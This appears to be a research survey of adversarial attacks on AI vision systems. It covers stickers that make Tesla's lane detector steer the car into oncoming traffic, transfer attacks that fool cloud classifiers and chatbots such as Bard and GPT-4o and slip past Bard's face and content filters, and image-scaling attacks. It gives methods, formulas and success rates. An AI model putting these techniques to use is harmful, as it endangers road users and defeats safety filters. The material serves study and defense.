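Particle swarm optimization, which Keen had already used on the wipers, found the highest score and had the highest average over its ten best markings. Only the bee colony settled faster, but on much lower scores. Jing and colleagues attribute the result to the properties in the last two columns. A particle uses its score to choose a direction instead of moving at random, and a good marking found by one particle immediately guides the other 29. Beetle swarm optimization also has both properties but came second to the simpler method, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers used the top-ten average to rule out a lucky find, but ten particles from one search influence each other, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate searches.

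The researchers also tried to find a small marking without particle swarm optimization, by starting with a large one and shrinking it. The first marking, 20 cm wide and 3 m long, scored 24. Reducing the width to 1 cm raised the score to 75, reducing the length to 52 cm raised it to 245, and moving the marking to 12.90 m from the camera raised it to 369. This took 1,262 trials, whereas particle swarm optimization reached a score of 450 in 87.

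The gap in speed is partly due to the setup of the comparison, since 1,001 of the 1,262 trials tested every centimeter of distance between 10 and 20 m. Larger steps would have avoided most of those trials. The gap in score is more informative, because the best length depends on the distance, and a method that fixes one before trying the other can miss the best combination.

The researchers then repeated the search for one to five markings at angles up to 30 degrees, on both sides of the car. The number of markings made little difference. For a false lane on the left, the average score was 466 with straight markings, peaked at 539 at 5 degrees and fell to 268 at 30 degrees. Scores on the right were lower throughout. All of these figures come from the same picture.

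### Stickers on the road

The scores above measure only the detector, so the road tests matter more. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also includes tracking, planning and control.

For the road tests, the researchers took a picture at the site with the car's camera, searched for the best marking and laid it out with white stickers. One version used a single strip 1.5 m long, and the other used two 40 cm strips with 70 cm between them. All the strips were 1 cm wide. The stickers were more conspicuous than the digital markings because the researchers could not reproduce a precise increase in brightness outdoors.

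The researchers drove toward the stickers from 15 m to 3 m away, recording 60 lane images. With a single straight strip, the network detected a false lane over the whole range, most strongly between 12 and 5 m. With two strips, the false lane was strongest between 7 and 5 m. Turning the strips by 15 or 30 degrees clearly weakened the false lane. The attack worked in both bright and dark surroundings, and at 7 m or more the two strips worked better in the dark.

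At 40 km/h a car covers those 12 m in about 1.1 seconds, so a short sticker can guide it only briefly, but at a crossroads that is enough. The researchers laid markings at one and let the car drive through in Autosteer mode, at an average of more than 40 km/h. The car swerved left when the network detected the false lane. As in 2019, it then mistook the real center line for the right edge of its lane, which kept it in the lane for oncoming traffic after it had passed the stickers. It ended up 5.1 m from its proper path, and nobody touched the controls during the maneuver.

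This is better evidence than Keen's 2019 account, but it is a single recorded drive, with no success rate and no dimensions for the stickers at that crossroads.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) classes the method as impractical, because the attacker has to reverse-engineer Autopilot, extract its internal images and repeat the search for every location. But an attacker might be able to skip the search and lay a thin white strip, since three of the five best markings were 1 cm wide and all five were much longer than they were wide. Jing and colleagues could have settled the point by testing a marking from one place in another, but they did not.

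### Whether a driver could react in time

Jing and colleagues argue that a driver could not prevent the swerve. They calculate that the car needs 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 m sideways, while drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to an unexpected event.

They present the 0.918 seconds as a consequence of the speed, not as a reading from the video. The figure can be reconstructed. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m per second, a car travels 10.2 m in 0.918 seconds. To end up 5.1 m to the side, it must travel at an angle *a* to the road such that

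sin *a* = 5.1 / 10.2 = 0.5, so *a* = 30°.

The calculation therefore assumes that the car is already pointing 30 degrees away from the road at the start and then travels straight at constant speed. At 10 degrees, the same displacement would take 2.6 seconds.

A real car starts out pointing along the road and has to turn. If it accelerated sideways at a constant rate, covering 5.1 m in 0.918 seconds would require 2 × 5.1 / 0.918², or about 12 m/s². That is more than the acceleration of gravity and beyond the grip of ordinary tires. At 3 m/s², a brisk but realistic swerve, the car would need about 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacted in 1.35 seconds could begin correcting before the car moved the full 5.1 m.

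But the danger begins well before that point. At the same 3 m/s², the car would be 2.2 m off course after 1.20 seconds and 2.7 m after 1.35 seconds. That is probably far enough to put much of it in the oncoming lane, where a crash would depend on the traffic. The conclusion that an average driver reacts too late to stay out of that lane still holds, although the figure given to support it is wrong.

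Research on drivers gives the argument some further support. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an experiment in which a strong crosswind pushed a partially automated car into the oncoming lane. Drivers took 1.27 seconds on average to start steering, compared with 0.69 seconds when driving manually. Doing another task at the same time added as much as 0.3 seconds. Reaction times under automation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.61 seconds.

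A false lane may also be harder to notice than a gust of wind. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for cases in which an automated car makes a mistake without alerting the driver. Autopilot's mistake at the crossroads fits this description because its network detected a lane with high confidence.

### Proposed defenses

Jing and colleagues suggested changes to the lane detector and the way the car uses its output, but did not test them. The detector could reject lines that are unusually small or turn too sharply, and Tesla could add pictures of deceptive markings to its training data. The steering system could use other information from the camera, such as the presence of oncoming cars, or check the lane against data from radar, sonar, GPS or LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light). The car could also warn the driver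 about a suspicious lane and hand back control.

A minimum line width seems the simplest of these measures. The best markings were between 1 and 5 cm wide, much narrower than ordinary lane paint. An attacker could respond with a wider sticker, but a driver would be more likely to see it. The limit might also make the car miss some worn lines.

Filtering the image before it reaches the network looks less promising. Sato and colleagues tested five methods, including blurring and image compression, against their printed road patches in OpenPilot. At filter settings that didn't impair normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Their standard patches were 5.4 m wide and 36 m long, so blurring might work better against a thin strip.

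Comparing successive frames helps more. The shadow study used sunlight shining through holes in a canopy to draw false lane lines on the road. Tracking lanes over time stopped the system from accepting 58.5% to 68% of them. The system still accepted a substantial share, but an attacker would have to keep the false lane consistent as the car approached.

Warnings come too late for the driver to take over unless the car detects the problem early. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that two real cars alerted the driver 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, while drivers need about 2.72 seconds on average to take over. Sato and colleagues tested a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 45 km/h. They fed a recorded attack into its lane output, and the car hit cardboard obstacles in all ten trials. The lane-departure warning did not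 sound because it relied on the same detector that the attack had fooled, and automatic emergency braking never engaged.

An independent source of information, such as LiDAR or a detailed road map, would avoid this shared error. But Sato and colleagues priced LiDAR at $4,000 or more per unit in 2020 and noted that detailed maps need constant maintenance. Tesla had rejected such maps for Autopilot as "non-scalable". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* explains that Tesla's cars still depend on cameras, so the company is more likely to adopt a check that uses the camera image.

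### Tesla's later systems

The 2021 paper describes software from early 2018, so it cannot show whether Tesla had made the detector less sensitive by the time the paper appeared. Tesla confirmed the effect to the researchers without mentioning a fix, a response that a later section examines.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on Tesla's camera-only systems of 2025 or 2026. *Phantom Menace* describes an older test in which a team led from Ben-Gurion University projected false lane markings in front of a Tesla on Autopilot. Jing and colleagues objected that this worked only in the dark and that a driver could easily see the projection. According to Digital Trends, the US road safety regulator has been examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility since well before 2026, and stepped up the inquiry in March 2026. The inquiry covers glare and dust,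 not deliberate deception.

Researchers have mostly moved to vehicles they can open up or build themselves. In the shadow study, a car with a Comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, left its lane and hit a barrier. In a separate test under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the pattern, which suggests that drivers can miss a false lane, but not that they would miss Keen's stickers. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used the researchers' own automated car on closed roads. *TwinIR* (2026) attacked road mapping with infrared lasers, using a test vehicle that stayed below 10 km/h and only recorded images. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a small model car. In the closest recent work on cars that people can buy, UC Irvine researchers (2025) fooled sign recognition with stickers on stop and speed-limit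 signs, not on the road.

Tesla has since changed the design that Keen analyzed. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), version 12 of Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to steering with a single neural network, and version 14 uses a model about 30 times larger. Such a system may have no separate lane image for an attacker to read. Without one, the attacker could not calculate *L* and would have to judge each marking by its effect on the car's path.

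This makes the 2021 search harder to repeat, but does not make the car immune to stickers. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports simulated attacks with physical patches on research systems that also plan a path directly from sensor data. On one recorded drive, the patches raised the collision rate of two such systems from 16.7% to 33.3%, but never caused wrong-way driving. The patches did not imitate lane lines, so the result is weak evidence of how a network of this kind would respond to a thin white strip at a crossroads.

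## Attacks carried over from a substitute model to cloud services and chatbots

Keen owned a Tesla, so it could run pictures through the neural networks in the car. A cloud service keeps its model on the vendor's servers, so an outsider sees only the reply to each picture submitted. Attacks that rely on those replies alone cost money, and the vendor may notice them. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) cites one such attack that needed 104,342 queries on average.

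A transfer attack is prepared on substitute models, so it needs hardly any queries to the target. Researchers at Baidu used this method against American image classifiers in 2019 and 2020, and a group from Tsinghua University and RealAI used it against chatbots in 2023.

### Why an attack carries over

Chatbots that accept pictures usually contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers summarizing its content. Researchers call this list an embedding. The chatbot's language model writes its answer from the embedding, so a large enough change to the embedding also changes the answer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, took several public encoders *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ and looked for the change *d* to a picture *x* that would

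maximize Σᵢ ‖*fᵢ*(*x* + *d*) − *fᵢ*(*x*)‖², with ‖*d*‖∞ ≤ ε.

The sum measures the total distance between the embeddings of the altered picture and those of the original, across all the encoders. The expression ‖*d*‖∞ is the largest change to any single color value. Dong and colleagues set ε at 16/255, so no value could change by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255, or about 6%.

At each small step of the search, the attacker computes the gradient of the sum, shifts the picture in a direction that increases the sum, and pulls back any value that has passed the limit. Dong and colleagues took 500 steps per picture, all on their own computers and without contacting the service they wanted to fool.

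An attack built on a substitute model can still work on a cloud service because separately trained models learn similar features. Goodman explains this with a network that recognizes cats. Its early layers respond to edges and lines, and its last layers respond to eyes and noses. Any model that recognizes cats needs similar features. Many developers also start from the same few public networks and retrain only part of them. A change that hides the eyes and nose from one network is therefore likely to hide them from another.

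The substitute doesn't have to match the target closely. If *F* is the target's score for the correct label, a small change *d* to the picture alters that score by about ∇*F* · *d*. The attacker doesn't know ∇*F*, but he only needs *d* to point partly against it. Suppose that all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 color picture matter equally to the target, and that the attacker's change pushes 55% of them in the direction that lowers the score and 45% in the direction that raises it. The attack then has 10% of the effect of one computed on the target itself. Since attacks with full access to the target are often far stronger than they need to be, a tenth of the effect may be enough.

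An attacker uses several substitute models because a change that fools only one may exploit a quirk that the target lacks. Fooling several at once makes it more likely that the change affects something they all depend on. Dong and colleagues tested this on 20 pictures. They fooled Google's Bard on at most one picture with one encoder as the substitute, on two or three with two encoders, and on four with all three. These counts are small, but later work with many more substitutes found the same trend.

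### Baidu's tests of cloud classifiers

Baidu X-Lab tested image-labelling services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller American company. It used 100 photographs of cats and counted an attack as successful if the service's top label was anything other than "cat".

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, began with changes that require no machine learning at all. They added random noise, turned 1% to 4% of the values black or white, rotated the picture by 45 to 180 degrees, or reduced it to a single color or to gray. Anyone can do this with a few lines of code and a free image library. They also tried what they called image fusion, which blends the cat *O* with a busy background picture *B*:

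*x*′ = α*O* + (1 − α)*B*.

| Service | Unaltered cats labeled correctly | Fooled by simple transformations | Fooled by image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

The rates appear to come from the most effective setting for each service, so an average rotation or amount of noise would succeed less often. The figures for Microsoft may also be too high, because its service mislabeled 42 of the 100 cat pictures before they were altered, and Goodman and Wei do not say that they excluded those pictures. If they included them, the success rate would be 42% even without an attack.

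Image fusion is also weaker evidence than the last column suggests. It succeeded almost every time when α was between 0.1 and 0.2, but at those values the background supplied at least 80% of the blend. Goodman and Wei point out that a person can still see the cat at 0.2. But the image resembles a double exposure, and a service that labels the background has arguably described most of it.

The services' failures on simple transformations are harder to excuse, because these changes also happen by accident. People upload rotated photographs, and cheap cameras produce noise. Goodman and Wei never corrupted more than 4% of a picture with black and white dots, while an earlier team they cite had to corrupt 14.25% on average to mislead Google's service. Part of the difference may come from how each team counted a wrong label.

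The simple transformations worked much less well against Amazon's service than against the others. Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon cleaned up pictures before classifying them but could not check, so they tested ordinary precautions on a small classifier of their own that recognized four kinds of animal. Filters and more varied training pictures raised its accuracy from 50% to 95% on pictures with black and white dots, and from 70% to 80% on rotated pictures, but only from 25% to 40% against image fusion. A vendor could therefore have fixed much of the problem with standard methods. Such preprocessing can also open the way to new attacks, such as those on image resizing in the next section.

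For the transfer attack, Goodman used ResNet-152, a public image classifier, as the substitute. Goodman kept the layers that extract features as they were, and retrained only the last layer on labels from the cloud service. The attack then increased a loss with two parts:

*J* = *J*(class) + β ‖*L*(*x* + *d*) − *L*(*x*)‖, with β = 0.1.

The class term rewards a wrong label. In the second term, the feature term, *L* is the output of the last layer that extracts features, so this term rewards a picture whose features differ from the original's, whatever its label. Without it, an attack may do no more than push the picture across the substitute's boundary between two labels, and the target's boundary can be somewhere else. All four services were more vulnerable when Goodman included the feature term.

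The attack needed only two queries per picture, presumably one to get a label for training and one to submit the altered version. Goodman reports a success rate of "over 90%" in the abstract and "almost 90%" in the conclusion, and shows each service's results only as curves on a chart, so the overall rate can only be given as about 90%.

How visible the changes were is less clear. Goodman measured picture quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is

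PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change to a color value. Goodman accepted anything above 20 decibels. But 20 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 25.5 steps out of 255, which is more than Dong and colleagues allowed for any single value. The altered pictures may have looked better than the threshold required, though passing it doesn't prove that a person would miss the change.

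Goodman also tried an ensemble of five public networks. As the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 200, the typical change fell from about 12 brightness levels to about 2, by the same formula. Goodman inferred that these finely tuned pictures would transfer less well, because they fit the substitutes too closely and wouldn't survive a service's preprocessing. Goodman reports no success rates for the ensemble, so this is a guess.

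The attack assumes that the cloud services use features like those of public networks. Goodman could not check this directly either, though the high success rate supports it. The assumption may not hold for every kind of product, since Goodman notes that few public models recognize pornography or violence, and someone attacking a filter for such pictures would have fewer substitutes.

Neither paper records whether or when X-Lab told the four vendors, or how they responded. The lab had already presented the transfer attack at the DEF CON China hacking conference in 2019, so the vendors could have learned of it there. Both papers end with the hope that cloud providers "will not continue to forget this battlefield", but an appeal to the industry doesn't replace a report to a vendor. X-Lab tested no Chinese service in these two studies, so the results don't show whether Baidu's own image recognition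 would have done any better.

### Bard and three other chatbots

In September 2023, Dong and colleagues tried the method on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had recently begun to accept pictures. They took 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples and altered them to fool three public encoders, ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2. Then they asked Bard to describe each picture.

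The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, so errors only in color, number or background didn't count. This strict standard makes the results easier to trust than a count of changed labels. In one successful attack, Bard described a panda's face as a painting of a woman. The researchers later submitted the same 100 pictures to Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

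| Chatbot | Wrong on original pictures | Wrong on altered pictures | Refused altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Bing Chat rejected 30 of the 100 pictures because it detected noise in them, and got 26 of the other 70 wrong. Its error rate was therefore 26% if refusals are counted and 37% if they are left out. Bard got 22 of 95 wrong, or 23%. A refusal is better for the user than a confident error, so Bing Chat's noise check did some good. GPT-4V refused nothing and tended to give vague descriptions instead, which the researchers think raised its error rate.

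ERNIE Bot, the Chinese product, did much worse than the American ones. It misidentified the main object almost four times as often as Bard and nearly twice as often as GPT-4V, a gap far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100. Dong and colleagues call it the least robust of the four but do not explain why. Baidu may have used an encoder that resembled one of the substitute models, or trained it on less varied pictures. In this study, Chinese researchers exposed weaknesses in a Chinese product as well as in Western ones.

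Dong and colleagues tested a second attack, this time on Bard's whole process of turning a picture into text. They used three public chatbots as substitutes and searched for changes to each picture that would make all three produce a chosen wrong sentence. The attack fooled Bard on only 10% of the pictures. The researchers suggest that image encoders from different makers resemble each other more than language models do, which fits the explanation based on shared features.

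Attacks on Bard's filters were more serious than making it misdescribe a panda, which harms nobody. The filters exist to stop people who want to misuse the product, and those people have a strong motive to prepare a picture carefully. One filter blocked pictures containing human faces, to protect privacy, and another blocked violent or pornographic pictures.

Dong and colleagues used public face detectors as substitutes for the face filter. At the usual limit of 16/255, only 4% of the pictures from one collection and 8% from another, low-resolution collection got past it. Doubling the limit made the changes more visible and raised the rates to 7% and 38%. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* reported that 38% of images bypassed the face detector, the highest of these four results. The other filter failed on 36 of 100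 pictures at the usual limit. For that test the researchers reused the attack on descriptions, because some public filters of this kind are built on encoders such as CLIP. The change could also spoil the description the attacker wants, but the researchers found pictures that passed the filter and that Bard then described correctly.

#### University or company research

Dong and colleagues list Tsinghua University and RealAI under their nine names, without indicating who belonged to which. The South China Morning Post credited Tsinghua and did not mention RealAI. The code is posted on the online account of Tsinghua's machine-learning group. Four of the nine listed both affiliations in a 2024 paper on the same subject, so at least some of them probably worked for both at the time of the Bard study.

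This is best described as joint research by a university and its spin-off, RealAI. It differs from Keen's work on Tesla, which a corporate security team carried out and announced under its own company's name. But the paper gives no way to separate RealAI's commercial interest in publicity from the academic one.

#### What the vendors could have known

In *Attack Bard* (2023), Dong, Chen and colleagues do not mention telling Google or any of the other vendors, and they quote no reply. Their dates leave little time for a private report before publication. They tested Bard between September 10 and 15, 2023, and published the first version of the paper the same month. They tested GPT-4V on October 13 and, according to the study's code page, published the result the next day, so OpenAI could have had at most about a day's notice of its model's score.

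The *Attack Bard* page also provides the attack code and a set of finished adversarial pictures for readers to try on other models. Researchers who study adversarial examples customarily publish their code so that others can check the results and develop defenses, although doing so for an ordinary software flaw would amount to publishing a working exploit before a patch existed. Dong and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where such releases are normal. A vendor also could not have patched the problem quickly.

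### Newer models

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Baidu have all replaced the models tested in 2023, so the attack success rates from that year don't apply to their current models. Tests on the newer models show that transfer attacks became much more effective over the following 18 months, partly because attackers improved their methods.

In November 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens as the number of substitutes grows. All five authors belonged to both Tsinghua and RealAI. Using up to 64 public image classifiers, they found that the success rate on other classifiers followed

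success rate = α log *T* + *C*,

where *T* is the number of substitutes, and α and *C* depend on the target and the conditions. Under this rule, each doubling of *T* adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 substitutes to 64 therefore helps as much as going from one to two. The rule can't hold indefinitely, since no rate can exceed 100%, but it lets an attacker trade computing time for success without any new idea.

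However, Liu and colleagues found that simply adding up the gradients of many models doesn't work, because the gradients increasingly point in different directions and cancel out until the picture stops changing. They instead used a method that favors changes the models agree on, as Dong and colleagues had earlier.

Their attack on chatbots also differed in its aim. The 2023 study had tried to move a picture's embedding away from the original in any direction. Liu and colleagues wanted the chatbot to see a particular object, so they moved the embedding toward that of another picture *t* which showed the object:

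maximize Σᵢ cos[*fᵢ*(*x* + *d*), *fᵢ*(*t*)], with ‖*d*‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The substitutes were 12 public versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions.

A group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi reached similar rates with only three versions of CLIP in March 2025. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier attacks spread their changes almost evenly over the picture, like meaningless noise. Around 20% of the chatbots' answers to failed attacks used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The group therefore cropped a random part of the picture at every step, enlarged it to full size, and moved its embedding toward the target. Because the crops overlapped, recognizable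 details of the target object built up, especially near the center.

The table gives the rates from both groups. The figures from Tsinghua and RealAI are averages over five target objects.

| Model | Tsinghua and RealAI, ε = 8/255 | Tsinghua and RealAI, ε = 16/255 | MBZUAI, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 47% | 86% | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | not tested | not tested | 95% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | not tested | not tested | 94% |
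| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32% | 78% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | not tested | not tested | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38% | 73% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | not tested | not tested | 37% |
| Hunyuan-Vision (Tencent) | 47% | 84% | not tested |
| Qwen-VL Plus (Alibaba) | 58% | 86% | not tested |

The large gap between Chinese and American products had disappeared by late 2024, at least for the two Chinese models in the table. Tencent's model did about as well as GPT-4o. Alibaba's was the easiest to fool with small changes but no easier to fool than GPT-4o with larger ones. ERNIE Bot's poor result in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about Chinese chatbots in general.

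These success rates depend heavily on the test. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 73% of the time in one study and 29% in the other, with the same limit on changes to each pixel. Liu and colleagues used four times as many substitute models. They also counted a success whenever the chatbot's description mentioned the target object, even if it mentioned the original too. Li and colleagues had a language model compare the chatbot's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture, and counted a success only if it scored their similarity above 0.3. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

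Success also depended on the target object. Liu and colleagues claim a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o, which they reached when the target was a cat, a ship or a bird. The rate was 89% for a deer and only 52% for a car.

The MBZUAI attack's success rate falls considerably under a stricter standard. Li and colleagues wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the model's answer. GPT-4o's answers contained at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures, but every keyword for only 13%. The attack can usually make a model report something related to the target picture, but seldom the whole scene.

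Both groups also found that the success rate depends strongly on how much each pixel is allowed to change. When Li and colleagues reduced the limit from 16/255 to 8/255, the rate fell from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 4/255 it was 26% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude. They don't explain why the attack worked so much less often on Claude. Claude's encoder may differ more from CLIP than the other models' encoders do. If so, an attacker with more suitable substitutes could close the gap, as the higher rate in the Tsinghua and RealAI study suggests.

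Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, gave no clear protection. With reasoning, the attack fooled Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly more often (81%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly less often (35%). Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model usually has the same encoder as its ordinary counterpart, so it reasons about a picture the encoder has already misread.

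They also reran the method from the Bard study as a targeted attack, and it succeeded on only 4% to 9% of pictures, depending on the model. Making a model identify one chosen object is harder than making it identify any wrong object, and the rerun kept the original study's small set of substitute models, so the low success rate doesn't mean that chatbots had become safer since 2023.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined whether an attacker needs more than one substitute model. At a computer security conference in Taipei in October 2025, they presented an attack built on a single general-purpose model and illustrated it with examples on GPT-4 and on services from Google and Baidu. If one substitute is enough, preparing an attack takes even less work.

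Defenses have not kept up well. Dong and colleagues had advised against adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, because it can make a model less accurate, often makes training take ten times as long, and may not protect against other kinds of change. They recommended cleaning each picture before the model processes it, for example with a generative model that redraws it without the noise. Liu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the Bard study, then tested a defense of this kind called DiffPure on ordinary classifiers. Using more substitute models raised their attack's success rate against it by more than 30%. This weakens the case for cleaning, though it may still stop a less determined attacker.

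Neither group says in the main text of its paper whether it told the vendors. Li and colleagues thank Google for a research award that helped pay for their work, which included attacks on Google's model, but the award doesn't show that Google received the results before publication.

The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, and their makers have since released several generations of successors. A rate measured on GPT-4.5 may not hold for a model from late 2026, which may have a different encoder or an extra check on incoming images. Attackers can also add newer public encoders to their set of substitutes.

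## Attacks on image resizing and face unlocking

The transfer attacks on cloud services and chatbots exploited what neural networks had learned, but products also include other steps. An image service resizes each picture before classifying it, and a phone that unlocks by face may also check that the face belongs to a live person looking at the screen. In 2019, researchers linked to Qihoo 360 attacked the resizing step, and Tencent researchers attacked the check for a live person. In 2021, RealAI used printed patterns to get past face unlocking on 19 phones.

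### How a picture can change when it shrinks

Most image classifiers accept only one input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a service must shrink nearly every photograph it receives. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues made pictures that show a sheep at full size and a wolf after shrinking. The two lead authors, from Tsinghua University and Xi'an Jiaotong University, did the work as interns at Qihoo 360's security labs, and one co-author was at the University of Georgia. Qixue Xiao had already described the basic idea with other colleagues in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017).

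The simplest way to shrink a picture, called nearest-neighbor scaling, copies one input pixel for each output pixel and throws the others away. When it reduces a picture from 4 by 4 pixels to 2 by 2, only four of the 16 pixels affect the result. In a made-up example, every pixel starts as light gray, with a brightness of 200 out of 255, and the algorithm keeps the pixels where the first and third rows meet the first and third columns. The attacker changes only those four:

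| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **20** | 200 | **60** | 200 |
| Row 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 3 | **60** | 200 | **20** | 200 |
| Row 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The full picture is still light, with an average brightness of 160. The shrunken picture has only 20 and 60 in the top row and 60 and 20 in the bottom row, so its average is 40 and it looks dark.

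A person would notice four dark dots among 16 pixels, but in a real photograph the pixels the attacker has to change are more thinly spread. Nearest-neighbor scaling of an 800 by 600 photograph to 224 by 224 keeps 50,176 of its 480,000 pixels, or about 10%, so the attacker can leave the other 90% unchanged. The attack is harder if the photograph is already close to the model's input size, because the algorithm then discards fewer pixels.

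Many products use bilinear scaling instead, which takes a weighted average of the pixels around each sampling point. When a picture shrinks a lot, many pixels can still lie too far from any sampling point to count. Working out the best changes by hand would be impractical, so Xiao and colleagues treated the task as an optimization problem. Given a full-size source picture *S* and a small target picture *T*, they looked for the attack picture *A* that would

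minimize ‖*A* − *S*‖, with ‖*L A R* − *T*‖∞ ≤ 0.01 × 255.

The matrices *L* and *R* contain the weights the scaling algorithm gives to the picture's rows and columns, so *L A R* is the shrunken version of *A*. The condition requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within about 2.5 brightness levels of the target. An attacker can read the weights from an open-source image library or recover them by shrinking a test picture and measuring the result. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Searches through a neural network, such as Keen's on the Tesla, have no such guarantee.

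In this attack, the classifier receives a picture of a wolf and correctly labels it a wolf, so a more accurate classifier would give no protection. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attack doesn't depend on the model, its training data or the features it has learned. The attacker therefore needs no substitute model.

### Tests on Microsoft's service and three Chinese ones

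A cloud service doesn't reveal its input size or scaling algorithm, but there are few likely choices. Xiao and colleagues considered 100 sizes, from 201 to 300 pixels on each side, and three algorithms in each of two common image libraries, for a total of 600 combinations. In each test image they hid four small pictures, of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, each of which would appear only when the image was scaled with one particular combination. The label the service returned then showed which combination it used.

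This let them cover all 600 combinations with 150 queries in a few minutes. An attacker needs to do this only once per service, unless the vendor changes its resizing. By comparison, the query-based attack Goodman cited against a cloud classifier needed more than 100,000 queries on average.

Microsoft Azure was the only Western service in the test. The other three belonged to Baidu, Alibaba (Aliyun) and Tencent. Each of the four services received a picture of a sheep with a wolf hidden in it.

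| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred algorithm | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227 × 227 | Bilinear | Wolf, 98% |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | Bicubic | Grey wolf, 94% |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | Bilinear | Grey wolf, 49%; white wolf, 30% |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | Bilinear | Grey wolf, 88% |

In a larger test, the researchers hid the same picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. The three Chinese services gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label every time. Azure tagged more than 60% of the pictures as a sheep with a confidence above 0.9. The lower figure doesn't prove that Azure was safer, because Azure returns several tags and a description instead of one ranked list of labels, and the researchers measured its success differently.

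The researchers did not ask people whether the altered photographs looked normal, and they concede that a dark picture hidden in a white one leaves visible dots. The results therefore show that the services were easy to deceive, but not how often a person would have noticed something odd in the same picture.

An image-resizing attack could get a banned picture past a content filter, because the filter would check a shrunken version that looked harmless while users saw the original. An attacker could also add pictures to a public training collection that look correctly labeled at full size but show something else when a developer resizes them. Xiao and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had done this.

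The researchers reported the problem to all four companies, which replied before the paper was published. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent confirmed it and were working on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions with the researchers. The paper gives no dates for the reports or replies, and none of the companies had told the researchers of a finished fix by the time it was published.

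### Changing the resizing algorithm

A product with its own camera can refuse any picture of the wrong size, but a service that accepts uploads cannot. Xiao and colleagues also suggested removing a few random rows or columns before shrinking a picture, so that the attacker can't predict which pixels will affect the result. Another of their suggestions was to compare the picture before and after shrinking. In one example, the brightness distributions before and after had a similarity of 0.96 for an ordinary photograph and 0.50 for an attack picture. *Decamouflage* (2020) presents another system for detecting attack pictures.

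A vendor can also switch to area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block. This removes the cause of the problem, since common algorithms give some pixels far more weight than others. In the example above, area scaling would produce 155 and 165 in the top row and 165 and 155 in the bottom row, so the small picture would stay light like the large one. To bring a block's average down to 20, the attacker would have to darken the whole block, which a person would see.

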